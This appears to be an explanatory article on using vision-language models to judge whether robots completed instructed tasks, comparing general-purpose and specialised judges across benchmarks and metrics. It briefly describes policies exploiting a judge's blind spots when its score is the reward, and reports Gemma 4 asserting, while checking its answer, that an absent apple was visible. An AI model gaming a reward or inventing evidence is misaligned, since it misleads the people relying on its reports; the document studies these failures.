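# Using vision-language models to judge whether a robot did what it was told

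## What a language-based judge of robot behaviour is

A language-based judge of robot behaviour is a model that takes a recording of a robot and a sentence describing a task, and returns a score for how well the robot did the task. Researchers use these judges to measure how well robots perform, sort recorded data, train robots by trial and error, and monitor robots at work. The judges are built on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video along with text and answer in text. Chatbots that accept photographs use the same kind of model.

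Suppose someone gives a robot arm in a kitchen the instruction "put the mug in the sink." A learned program called the policy turns the robot's observations into movements, and the arm reaches, grasps, carries and stops. The recording of this one attempt is a rollout. A person can watch one rollout and judge whether the robot followed the instruction. But *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) reports that a single robot-learning experiment produces hundreds or thousands of rollouts. Someone or something has to sort the successes from the failures.

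### Tests, labels and classifiers

In a simulator, a few lines of code can check whether a robot did what it was told. In one task in the ManiSkill robot simulator, a humanoid robot puts an apple in a bowl. The source code counts a success when the apple's position is within 0.05 of the bowl's, in the simulator's units of length, and the hand is clear above the bowl. This check takes almost no computation, and it works because the simulator stores the exact position of every object. A camera on a real robot supports only an estimate, which is why *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of scoring robots, describes this kind of test as confined to simulation. Each test also works only for its own task. *RoboCasa365* (2026), a set of simulated kitchens, lists 65 basic tasks, including moving an object from the counter to the sink, and the rule for the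 apple and bowl can't be used to check whether a robot has closed the dishwasher.

On real hardware, engineers have often added sensors. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) list thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects and accelerometers to track the state of a door. Each new task needs new equipment. They also observe that people often find it easier to tell whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that can, which is a good argument for asking a person to judge the outcome.

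People also need rules if their scores are to be comparable. The quantitative success metrics for BridgeData, a large collection of robot demonstrations, have one rule per family of tasks. A bowl counts as lifted if it rises more than 5 mm at any point in the rollout. A tap lever has to end up between 80 and 90 degrees from vertical. An object meant for a container counts if it finishes inside, or if the gripper still holds it exactly above the container so that it would fall in on release. If that last rule were applied to putting a mug in a sink, a mug still held above the sink would count as a success. *RoboColosseum* (2026), by contrast, gives its top grade for placing a mug on a coaster only if the robot has let go of the mug.

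The larger problem with human scoring is the time it takes. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoEval* that comparing OpenVLA thoroughly with rival policies took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot set-ups, and over 100 hours of human labour to reset scenes, run the robot and record results.

Training a classifier moves the labour to the start. For *MT-Opt* (2021), a system in which several robots learned many tasks together, researchers labelled about 5,000 images per task, including near misses such as an object beside the plate instead of on it. They had to keep labelling as the lighting and background changed and as the robots got into states that the labelled images didn't cover. One network served all the tasks, but it identified each task by an ID, which carries no information about a task missing from the training data.

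AutoEval considerably reduced the human effort required. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM on about 1,000 images per task, which took them less than ten minutes to collect, and they estimated that setting up a new automated test station takes one to three hours of human effort. One of their tasks, "put the eggplant in the blue sink", is similar to the mug case. In a 50-trial check of that task, the classifier misclassified three failures as successes. This works well for a single task, but each new task needs its own images and training run. A few hours per task is manageable for the five tasks that AutoEval covered, but it adds up to a lot of work for the hundreds of tasks that policies following ordinary language are supposed to handle.

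### The task becomes an input

Describing the task in words removes the step that has to be repeated. Early versions used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, and treated the match between the camera image and a description of the goal as a reward. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this history. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) then recast the problem as a yes-or-no question about a short video, such as "Did the robot successfully put the mug in the sink?" Most current judges build on one of these two ideas.

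Written as a function, a judge is

score = J(instruction, visual evidence).

The evidence can be a single image, a few frames, a whole video or several camera views. The judge J stays the same from task to task, and only its inputs change. Those inputs do not include object coordinates, contact forces or the policy's internal workings, so the same J can in principle score any policy on any robot that has a camera. But if no camera shows whether the mug went over the edge of the sink, the score is a guess.

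The judge in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), for example, takes the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras, and returns the probability that the robot had completed the instruction by the end of the attempt. Chen counts a dropped object, a wrong placement, an unfinished attempt and the wrong task as failures. An attempt in which the robot lifts a bowl and then drops it therefore fails, although it passes under BridgeData's 5 mm rule. Even with the instruction as an input, somebody still has to decide what the instruction means.

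### What the score can be

The judge's simplest output is pass or fail. A probability also shows how confident the judge is, such as 0.95 when the mug is in the sink, or perhaps 0.55 if the arm hides it in the last frame. A grade rates the result on a short scale. *RoboColosseum* grades its coaster task from no meaningful progress, through lifting the mug and bringing it over the coaster, to a mug at rest and released. All three are outcome scores, because the judge assigns them to a finished rollout.

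A progress score is an estimate of how much of the task is done, made while the robot is still moving. It might be 0.6 when the arm has the mug halfway to the sink. A preference indicates which of two rollouts of the same task is better, without showing whether either was good enough.

Several of these outputs are numbers between 0 and 1, so they are easy to confuse. If the robot stops with the mug half-carried, a progress score of 0.6 is reasonable, but a 0.6 probability that the finished rollout succeeded is badly wrong. For this reason, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sort 114 methods by the question each output is used to answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that progress is also harder to estimate because it depends on history. A mug in the gripper above the counter looks the same whether the robot is on its way to the sink or has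 just taken the mug back out. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the richer outputs, whatever their format, all depend on being able to tell whether the task succeeded.

### How to score the judge

Take ten rollouts of the mug task. Eight end with the mug in the sink and two do not. The judge returns a probability for each, and anything above 0.5 counts as a pass. (The numbers are invented.)

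| What happened | Judge's scores | Passed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mug in the sink (8 rollouts) | 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 | 7 of 8 |
| Mug left on the rim | 0.75 | yes |
| Mug dropped on the counter | 0.45 | no |

The mug on the rim is a false acceptance, meaning a failed rollout that the judge calls a success. The success with a score of 0.40 is the opposite error, a false rejection. Eight of the ten verdicts are right, so plain accuracy is 80%, which is no better than a program that passes every rollout would get.

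Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It is the mean of the share of successes that the judge passes and the share of failures that it rejects. Here the judge scores (7/8 + 1/2) / 2, or about 0.69. The program that passes everything scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50, the same as guessing. Du et al. and Navasardyan et al. both report balanced accuracy because their test sets hold unequal numbers of successes and failures.

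AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, so unlike balanced accuracy, it doesn't depend on the cut-off. Eight successes and two failures make 16 pairs. Six successes score above the mug on the rim and seven score above the dropped mug, so AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Moving the cut-off up to 0.78 would reject both failures but also one more success, and balanced accuracy would rise to about 0.88 with AUROC unchanged. A judge can therefore rank rollouts well and still give poor verdicts at the chosen cut-off.

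The judge passed eight of the ten rollouts, and eight were successes, but two of its verdicts were wrong. It passed one failure and failed one success, so the success rate it reports is correct only by luck.

### New in what way?

Researchers call a judge open-vocabulary when it accepts any task that someone can put into words. Such a judge will return a score for "put the mug in the sink", "unclip the cable", or nearly anything else, but the term doesn't imply that the score is accurate.

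The related term zero-shot means that the judge had no training examples of the task at hand. In practice people use it, and the looser "held-out", for several kinds of novelty:

- New wording. Du and colleagues want a model that has learned to recognise success at "lift a rubber duck" to cope with "lift a toy duck object" as well.
- A new object, such as a mug of an unfamiliar shape or colour.
- A new task, where the robot has to bring about a kind of change that the training data did not include.
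- A new robot, whose arm and gripper look different and hide different parts of the scene.
- A new camera position.
- A new laboratory, which tends to change the table, the lighting, the objects and the camera all at once.

Chen's results show how much this matters, and they separate the kinds of novelty better than most. The judge reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 held-out rollouts of a low-cost arm called the SO-101. These rollouts came from new recording sessions, but in the same physical environment as some of the training data. Only 80 of them were of the two tasks absent from the robot training data, and on those the judge scored 92.5%. On 459 rollouts from combinations of laboratory, robot and camera that were not in the robot training data, balanced accuracy fell to 78.2%. The test sets also differ in their tasks and probably in difficulty, so novelty may not account for the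 whole drop. Still, the 95% figure is too optimistic as a forecast for a robot in another building.

### Four uses, and the price of an error

Judges have four uses. They compare policies by estimating how often each one succeeds. They filter data by picking the rollouts worth training on. They supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. A judge used this way is called a reward model. Judges also monitor robots at work, where the score determines whether the robot carries on, tries again or stops.

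If a judge's only error is to accept a mug left balancing on the rim of the sink, and a policy leaves the mug there in two rollouts out of a hundred, the judge will overstate that policy's success rate by two percentage points. This is harmless when comparing it with a policy that makes the same mistake equally often, but it can put the wrong policy ahead if the two are close and the other doesn't make that mistake. When the judge is used to filter training data, the same error lets in two bad examples. A false rejection would do less harm there, since it only discards a usable rollout.

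When the judge's score is used as a reward, the same blind spot can grow. The policy earns as much for the rim as for the sink, so if the rim is easier to reach, training pushes the policy towards it. The error may spread from two rollouts in a hundred to fifty while the score goes up. In 2019, Singh and colleagues described how a policy rewarded by an image-trained classifier seeks out whatever states the classifier rates highly, so the errors it exploits are false acceptances. Wan and colleagues distinguish this from filtering and comparison, where errors tend to average out because the rollouts weren't produced to raise the score. Training on a reward amounts to a search for its weak points, and one rare weak point can be enough to ruin it.

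Monitoring is demanding because the robot acts on each verdict as it arrives. Errors can't average out over many verdicts, and each verdict has to come early enough to be useful. If the judge accepts the mug on the rim, the robot moves on to the next job and the mug may end up on the floor. The same mistake can do more harm with a heavier load or a person nearby. Liang and colleagues tested 27 judges on real-robot videos and found that the strongest ranked whole rollouts well enough for selection and filtering, but none was good enough for monitoring or step-by-step rewards.

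## Choosing a judge for new tasks and robots

A laboratory that needs a judge for a new task or robot can prompt a general-purpose VLM or download a specialised judge, which is a VLM that researchers have trained further on scored robot rollouts. Specialised judges do well on robots and laboratories that resemble their training data. Elsewhere they lose most of their advantage, and several do worse than the models they started from. The evidence up to late 2026 favours starting with the strongest general-purpose model available. The exceptions are mainly laboratories that need progress scores, have a great many rollouts to score, or already have their own labelled rollouts.

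### What the early judges could transfer

Researchers used VLMs because they hoped the models' training on web images and text would carry over, so that a model that had seen thousands of mugs wouldn't need new labels when the mug changed colour. Du and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a VLM from DeepMind. They fine-tuned it separately on three kinds of video: software agents moving around a simulated house, a real arm inserting and removing gears, and people's first-person recordings of everyday chores. For the house and the gears, they could compare it with reward models that other researchers had designed and tuned for that one setting.

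Du and colleagues used the house environment to test how well the judges handled new language. On new attempts at familiar tasks, Flamingo reached 83.4% balanced accuracy and the task-specific model 80.6%. On tasks with unfamiliar content, such as arranging objects in a square when the training tasks had mentioned only arcs and triangles, Flamingo dropped to 59.3% and the task-specific model to 49.9%, which is no better than guessing. The difference is real, but people score about 88% on this data, so Flamingo's accuracy was still much closer to chance than to a usable level.

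The experiment with gears tested vision. It compared a single Flamingo model for all six tasks with six small image classifiers, one for each task.

| Inserting the medium gear | Task-specific classifier | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera, as in training | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Back camera | 53.1% | 89.8% |
| Front camera, unfamiliar objects in the basket | 85.0% | 95.6% |

Across the six tasks, Flamingo's scores fell by between 4.6 and 7.8 percentage points when the camera changed, while the classifiers' fell by between 11.5 and 48.3. The classifiers had scored higher before the change, though, especially on removing gears. They also scored higher on all three removal tasks when the basket contained unfamiliar objects. If the camera and the task never change, a small dedicated classifier may still be the better judge.

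The chores were the hardest test. After fine-tuning, Flamingo scored 99% on the videos it had trained on and 62% on new ones. Without fine-tuning it scored 50%, and only 52% with four worked examples in the prompt. Prompting alone was therefore not a serious option in 2023, and every gain in these experiments depended on training with labels from the same setting.

Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, found that a fine-tuned judge did little better than chance when both the robot and its surroundings changed. Luo fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, on 400 rollouts from the Bridge dataset of kitchens, sinks and tabletops. Balanced accuracy was 70.3% on 25 rollouts of new Bridge tasks. It was 52% on a task from another Berkeley dataset, in which a UR5 arm sweeps a cloth across a table, because the model labeled 94% of the successful rollouts as failures.

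Luo reached 95% accuracy by training on only 25 rollouts of the cloth task. Adding the 400 from Bridge, which came from another robot, lowered accuracy to 90%. These figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy on real failures, because Luo's "failures" were frames from earlier in successful demonstrations. It is easier to tell an unfinished sweep from a finished one than to spot a botched attempt.

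### Judges trained on many robots

One response to poor transfer is to train the judge on many more robots. But robot datasets contain few failures, because people mostly record demonstrations to show a robot how to succeed. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created examples of failure from successful demonstrations. Its main source was Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million demonstrations from many laboratories.

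Lee and colleagues had language models write new instructions for existing robot videos, so that the same video would show only partial progress or none. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot moved the pepper, but no progress on "clean the pot on the stove". A VLM rejected instructions that didn't fit the video. Lee and colleagues also clipped successful videos at earlier points, before the task was finished, and added successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score policies on a shared type of robot arm. Each rollout has a grade from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

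Lee and colleagues used the resulting 45,072 training examples to fine-tune two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM. They split the data by task description, so no original description appears in both the training and test sets, though robots, laboratories and cameras can. The test therefore measures transfer to new tasks and gives much less information about transfer to new robots.

On 2,831 test rollouts with human-checked grades, the open 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model had a mean absolute error of 0.665, meaning it was off by about two thirds of a grade on average. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5 mini, was slightly worse at 0.691, while the full GPT-5 had an error of 0.811. Qwen3-VL 8B, the model that RoboReward started from, had an error of 0.892.

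A model's error can vary widely from robot to robot, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one dataset from Austin and 1.366 on one from Tokyo. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of the 22 models on one Berkeley dataset, at 0.395, but its error was 1.491 on a Korean dataset in which the robot moves objects without grasping them. RoboReward 8B's error on a two-armed robot in Tokyo was 1.394, more than twice its average. A laboratory that chooses a judge from the overall ranking could easily pick one of the worse ones for its own robot.

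The constructed failures were essential, at least for this benchmark. When Lee and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter version without them, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. The untrained starting model had scored 1.032, so training on robot data with too few failures was worse than no training. But on the RoboArena rollouts, where the failures were real, leaving out the constructed ones made almost no difference (0.797 without them, 0.806 with them). Similarly, the 8B model improved on its starting model about three times as much on the Open X-Embodiment subsets as on RoboArena. Part of the gain may come from learning what relabelled and clipped videos look like, since the test set contains examples made by the same procedure.

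*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) handles failures differently, by training a model on comparisons as well as progress scores. Progress is easy to score in a successful demonstration, where frame *t* out of *T* gets *t/T*. No such rule works for a failed rollout, in which the robot may get halfway, drop the mug and start again. In a comparison, the model sees two recordings and one instruction, and has to pick the recording that better fulfils the instruction. If one recording shows a success and the other a failure at the same task, the right answer is clear, and nobody has to estimate how far the failed attempt got.

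The pairs come from three sources:

- A better and a worse attempt at the same task.
- Attempts at two different tasks, with the instruction for only one of them. This teaches the model that doing the wrong task well earns nothing.
- A successful video and a copy in which part of the video runs backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its own work.

The training loss is the sum of three terms, which cover the comparison, progress at each frame and success at each frame. *Robometer*'s appendix lists 108,118 trajectories from one two-armed mobile robot whose recordings end at unpredictable times after the task is over. These are too messy for progress scores but can still be used in comparisons. The full training set holds over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including RoboReward's examples.

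Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues collected 976 new recordings at three institutions, with several robots and camera positions that the training data did not include. This is a harder test of transfer than RoboReward's. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well each judge ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

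| Judge | Kendall's τ in unseen laboratories |
|---|---|
| Robometer 4B | 0.64 |
| Robometer 4B, trained on RoboReward's data only | 0.55 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted for progress on shuffled frames | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, probability of "true" when asked if the task is complete | 0.13 |

With no ties, 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order. Ties probably explain some of the gap, because RoboReward has only five grades and will often give two attempts the same one. The training method matters too. Robometer scored 0.31 when trained for progress alone. Adding comparisons without failed rollouts raised this to 0.54, and adding the failed rollouts raised it to 0.64. A model without a pretrained VLM scored 0.01, so the VLM's general knowledge contributed a lot.

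This is the strongest evidence for specialised judges, and it comes from unfamiliar laboratories, but it concerns only the ordering of attempts.

### Fourteen sources and a simpler question

FailBench tests only whether a judge can tell if an attempt succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public collections of robot data and kept 14, twelve from real robots and two from simulators. They drew 2,197 attempts, 1,176 of them failures, and used the original collectors' labels. About three quarters of the failures happened without anyone staging a mistake or editing a video, so they are closer to the failures a judge will see in use.

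Thirteen judges were tested: six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for robot work but not for judging it, and five specialised judges. The main score is balanced accuracy averaged over sources, leaving out one source that contains only failures. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, scored 0.75. Every specialised judge scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen.

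That comparison is a little unfair, because the specialised judges have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. So Navasardyan and colleagues also ran the model each judge started from, with the same prompt and images.

| Specialised judge | Balanced accuracy | Its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback 8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC 7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
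| FailSense 3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five scored lower than their own base models. For Guardian and FailSense, the gap is too small to mean much on its own. But Guardian came close to its base model only because of two of the sources, which its developers had created. On one of them, it scored 0.85 against its base model's 0.56. Without those two sources, Guardian's score falls to 0.596 and its base model's rises to 0.639, so the extra training helped only on data like Guardian's own.

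The general-purpose models were also uneven. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.60 and 0.90 depending on the source. It scored 0.89 to Gemma 4's 0.67 on rollouts of a robot moving items between bins, but 0.60 to Gemma 4's 0.71 on a large collection of human-operated attempts. No judge scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on fine contact between parts.

### How a judge can score 80% by rejecting everything

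RoboFAC's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on real robots, but FailBench measured 0.53 on data from the same source. Navasardyan and colleagues traced the difference to the mix of successes and failures. The original test had 960 failures and 244 successes, so a program that always answers "failure" would be right 79.7% of the time.

RoboFAC was doing almost exactly that. On FailBench's balanced sample from this source it rejected all 30 failures, but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (30/30 + 2/30) / 2 = 0.53. If the same two rates are applied to the original mix, plain accuracy comes out as

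(960 × 30/30 + 244 × 2/30) / 1,204 = 0.811,

which is within half a percentage point of the published figure. The judge hadn't become worse, and the earlier score had contained very little information about it.

The ViFailback test set has the same problem. It holds 445 failures and 55 successes, so a judge that rejects everything scores 89.0%. ViFailback reports 90.0% for the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B, one point more. Not all published scores shrink in this way. Guardian scored 0.74 and 0.85 on its own two sources, against published figures of 0.77 and 0.85. It helps to work out what a constant answer would score on the same test before trusting a judge's published accuracy.

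### RoboJev and the models of late 2026

The newest general-purpose models FailBench tested are Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. It did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or the other leading models of late 2026, so 0.77 does not show the limit of what prompting can achieve now. Chen tested several of the missing models in October 2026, alongside the specialised judge RoboJev.

Chen trained RoboJev on 52,598 rollouts, starting from JEV-27B-VL, an open model already tuned to give true-or-false decisions but not yet adapted to robots. A penalty kept RoboJev's answers close to the starting model's on some of the data, to preserve what that model could already do. The test covered the familiar SO-101 arm and 459 rollouts from unseen laboratories, from the collection that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues had assembled to test Robometer.

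| Judge | Visual evidence | SO-101, balanced accuracy | Unseen laboratories, balanced accuracy | Unseen laboratories, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 frames, plus final views from other cameras | 95.2% | 78.2% | 0.890 |
| Its starting model | same as RoboJev | 88.1% | 79.4% | 0.900 |
| Its starting model | 4 frames | 87.7% | 77.4% | 0.880 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3% | 77.8% | 0.862 |
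| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 92.8% | 79.1% | 0.865 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 frames | 91.9% | 73.9% | 0.861 |
| Robometer 4B | whole video | 67.7% | 59.8% | 0.818 |

The comparison between RoboJev and its starting model is the cleanest because both had identical images. On the familiar arm, training added 7.1 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 11.5). In unseen laboratories, AUROC went from 0.900 to 0.890, and the interval for that change runs from a loss of 0.022 to a gain of 0.003. Training therefore shows no sign of helping in unseen laboratories and may have slightly hurt. This agrees with FailBench, although the starting model here is larger and newer.

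An earlier, 4-billion-parameter RoboJev shows the trade-off more clearly. Chen tested it with between a quarter and all of the robot training's change to the model's weights. With a quarter of the change, it scored 84.0% on the familiar arm, the SO-101, and 72.6% in unseen laboratories. With the full change, it scored 89.1% and 61.4%, so stronger training improved the model on the familiar arm but made it worse elsewhere. The penalty in the 27-billion-parameter version seems to limit this damage, since a version without it had an AUROC of only 0.847 in unseen laboratories. Chen trained each version only once, so some of that difference could be luck.

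GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 saw only four frames from one camera. Astra still came within two percentage points of RoboJev on the familiar arm, a gap small enough to be chance. On two tasks that RoboJev had never trained on, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.3% and RoboJev 92.5%, a difference of only three verdicts in 80 rollouts. In unseen laboratories, RoboJev's AUROC was 0.028 higher than Astra's. RoboJev's extra frames may explain part of this gap, but its starting model also beat Astra with four frames. Another possible cause is that Chen read RoboJev's probability directly from the model's internal scores for "true" and "false", whereas the GPT and Claude models had to write a number.

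RoboJev was also trained partly on its competitors' labels. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled about a fifth of its training rollouts, 10,216 in all, which came from public community datasets. Chen kept a label only if both models were at least 90% confident in the same answer, and dropped it if Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged the rollout and disagreed. This filter removes doubtful cases, but not mistakes that all the models make with confidence, and RoboJev may have learned those. The results against human labels still stand. But if a laboratory uses Astra to double-check RoboJev, the two will probably share some errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges.

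### Why the results disagree

RoboReward finds that a model with specialised training beats the best general-purpose models. FailBench tests the same RoboReward model and finds that it does worse than the base model it was trained from. Both results can be correct because the two papers measure different things.

A judge can have a low average error on grades and still be poor at telling success from failure. Suppose one attempt succeeds, with a correct grade of 5, and another narrowly fails, with a correct grade of 4. A judge that gives both a 5 has a mean absolute error of 0.5, but it accepts the failure, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50. A judge that gives the success a 5 and the near miss a 1 gets both verdicts right, even though its mean absolute error is 1.5.

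FailBench includes 100 clips from RoboReward's benchmark, so the effect of switching from grades to pass-or-fail can be seen on clips from the same source. Navasardyan and colleagues counted grade 5 as a success and grades 2 and 3 as failures, and left out the ambiguous 4s. RoboReward 8B and its base model tied at 0.71 on this version, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.86. On the full benchmark, with grades, RoboReward had been well ahead of its base model and of Gemini 3 Pro, a different model from the same family as Flash. This is not a strict replication, because the sample is small and leaves out the outright failures with grade 1. Still, the switch to pass-or-fail seems to explain much of the difference in results.

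The source of the failures matters too. RoboReward's test includes many failures made by the same relabelling and clipping as its training data, while most of FailBench's are accidental failures from other people's robots. Robometer's results differ between two measurements on data from the same collection. It ordered attempts better than any rival its developers tested, but its pass-or-fail verdicts had a balanced accuracy of only 59.8% in Chen's comparison. Its AUROC of 0.818 shows that it separates successes from failures fairly well, so the default cut-off probably explains some of the low accuracy.

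Specialised judges can also fall behind newer general-purpose models. RoboReward and Robometer had to beat GPT-5 mini, but a judge released in late 2026 has to beat GPT-6 Astra. A specialised model doesn't improve after its release unless someone retrains it, while a robotics laboratory can benefit from a better general-purpose model just by changing which model it calls.

Google's robotics models fall between the two categories because they are broad VLMs with extra training for physical tasks. An early version, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, ranked 11th of 22 on RoboReward's benchmark, with an error of 0.906. Google DeepMind (2026) lists success detection among the specialities of version 1.6, released in April, along with better understanding of several camera views at once. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the next version has the highest accuracy on all the core capabilities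 tested, including success detection from images and from video. ER 2 is therefore an obvious candidate for a shortlist, but neither FailBench nor Chen's comparison includes it, so its rank against GPT-6 Astra or RoboJev in an unfamiliar laboratory is unknown. Extra robot training alone does not guarantee a good judge, as the two models of this type on FailBench's panel scored 0.61 and 0.54.

### Which judge to start with

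For a new robot in a new laboratory, a sensible first step is to prompt two or three of the strongest current VLMs and compare their verdicts with human labels on local rollouts, including many failures. Published rankings can help narrow down which VLMs to test, but they aren't enough for the final choice because scores vary so much from source to source. A simulator can also help narrow the list, because its rollouts don't need to be labeled by hand. In FailBench, the 13 judges ranked almost the same on simulated and real sources (rank correlation 0.95), but the differences between them were smaller in simulation.

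Combining judges helps only slightly. A majority vote of FailBench's three strongest models cost about three times as much as the best single model and scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for that model in the same run.

Some researchers now choose to skip specialised training. They argue that trained reward models typically need large robot datasets, many constructed failures, or a training run of their own, while a VLM can already answer questions about what it sees. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), for example, uses an unmodified VLM to verify success during reinforcement learning. This argument is stronger than it was in 2023, when an unmodified Flamingo did no better than guessing.

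A specialised judge makes more sense when the laboratory's arm and cameras closely match the training data, as with RoboJev and the SO-101. RoboJev takes about a quarter of a second per rollout on one high-end graphics processor, and Chen puts the computing cost at 19 cents per 1,000 verdicts, excluding video handling. A group with tens of thousands of rollouts to sort, or with recordings that it can't send to an outside company, might accept its slightly lower accuracy. A specialised judge also makes more sense for progress scores or comparisons between attempts. Robometer was built to produce these, whereas most of the evidence for general-purpose models concerns pass-or-fail verdicts.

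Laboratories with their own labelled rollouts can also fine-tune a judge. Luo needed only 25 rollouts for one simple task. With more data, a specialised judge can be a better starting point than a general model. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues fine-tuned both Robometer and its underlying Qwen model on about 11,000 trajectories from the RoboFAC dataset. Light fine-tuning on one graphics processor raised Robometer's Kendall's τ from 0.44 to 0.79, while the Qwen model, tuned the same way, reached only 0.07. Laboratories have to set aside some labelled rollouts for testing, because a judge tuned on one robot can look excellent on its training data, as Flamingo did with the household chores, and still fail on new recordings.

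## Where the judgements go wrong

A laboratory's own test set should include the kinds of rollout that judges most often get wrong, which are fairly predictable. Judges do best when they only need to see which object moved. They do worse when they have to tell whether two parts are touching, whether an action had its intended effect, whether the object and its destination match the instruction, or whether something the robot achieved earlier still holds.

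### Movement is easier to judge than contact

On FailBench, the same judge can be nearly perfect on clips from one source and close to chance on clips from another. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.95 balanced accuracy on 60 clips of a real arm from the RoboFAC dataset, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90. The failures in those clips are botched grasps and objects left in the wrong position or at the wrong angle, and most are visible from across the table.

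The same two models scored 0.58 and 0.60 on REASSEMBLE, in which a person operates an arm on a standard board of assembly tasks. The average over all 13 judges was 0.52. Each clip shows one short action, such as aligning, twisting or pushing a part. A peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that went in, and Navasardyan and colleagues note that the difference occupies a few dozen pixels of an image showing the whole workspace. The judges had footage from two outside cameras and a wrist camera, so the problem isn't simply a shortage of views.

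The set has only 124 REASSEMBLE clips, so each score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and the best of the 13 scores is only just distinguishable from guessing. Gemma 4, run later on the same clips, scored 0.61, which doesn't change that conclusion.

These scores are counts, but the explanation for them is an interpretation, because Navasardyan and colleagues did not label each clip by the evidence it requires. The two sources also differ in other ways. People made RoboFAC's mistakes on purpose, which may make them more obvious, while the assembly failures were accidents. A judge may also not know what a correctly assembled part looks like on that board. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, which could help a judge detect contact, but none of the judges received them. Whatever the cause, a laboratory that does assembly work has no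 good reason to trust a camera-only judge without testing it on that work.

### The apple that never reached the bowl

Judges also make mistakes when the evidence is plain. One FailBench source, REFLECT, consists of 30 scripted kitchen failures. In one of them, an arm has to put an apple in a bowl, but the apple drops from the gripper after about 63 seconds. In every later frame, the apple is out of view and the bowl is empty. A person could get this right from the final frame alone. Gemma 4 answered "success" and wrote in its reasoning, while checking that answer, that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

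Gemma described the result that usually follows when an arm carries an apple towards a bowl. The frames show an empty bowl, so poor visibility can't explain the error. Gemma's checking step should have caught the mistake, but it added a false observation to support it.

Navasardyan and colleagues found other cases where the model seemed to judge the approach instead of the result. It counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. It passed attempts in which the bowl was upside down throughout. It also passed an attempt in which the robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer, even though its reasoning left open whether the toy was inside.

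They call this a systematic bias towards "success" in their abstract, but the evidence for it is informal. They reviewed recordings and reasoning for a small share of the errors, without a fixed protocol, and mostly for Gemma 4, because they could inspect its reasoning. They say this review supports no statistical claims.

Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 12 of REFLECT's 30 failures in one run and 17 in a later one. The specialised judges RoboFAC and ViFailback make the opposite error and reject almost everything, so a laboratory has to measure whether its own judge accepts or rejects too many attempts.

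Navasardyan and colleagues found that Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, and the medians differed in the same direction. So the model was not getting hard cases wrong by answering them too quickly. But a hard case could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, so the comparison doesn't show that more reasoning is useless. A proper test of whether more reasoning helps would give the same model the same clips with different reasoning budgets.

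Different judges mostly fail on different attempts. For an average pair of judges, both were wrong on 28% of the attempts that at least one got wrong. Only 59 of the 2,197 attempts were misjudged by every judge other than RoboFAC and ViFailback. Most errors therefore come from how a particular model reads a recording, not from recordings that are impossible to judge.

### Scores that have to fall when the robot undoes its work

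FailBench has one label per attempt, so it can't show when a judge loses track of what is happening. Liang and colleagues released RRM-Bench-1K in November 2026 to test this second by second. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks, on three types of robot with one arm and two types with two. Learned policies controlled the robots, so nobody staged the failures. Many of the videos show the same attempt from another camera or with a narrower instruction, so there are fewer than 220 separate attempts.

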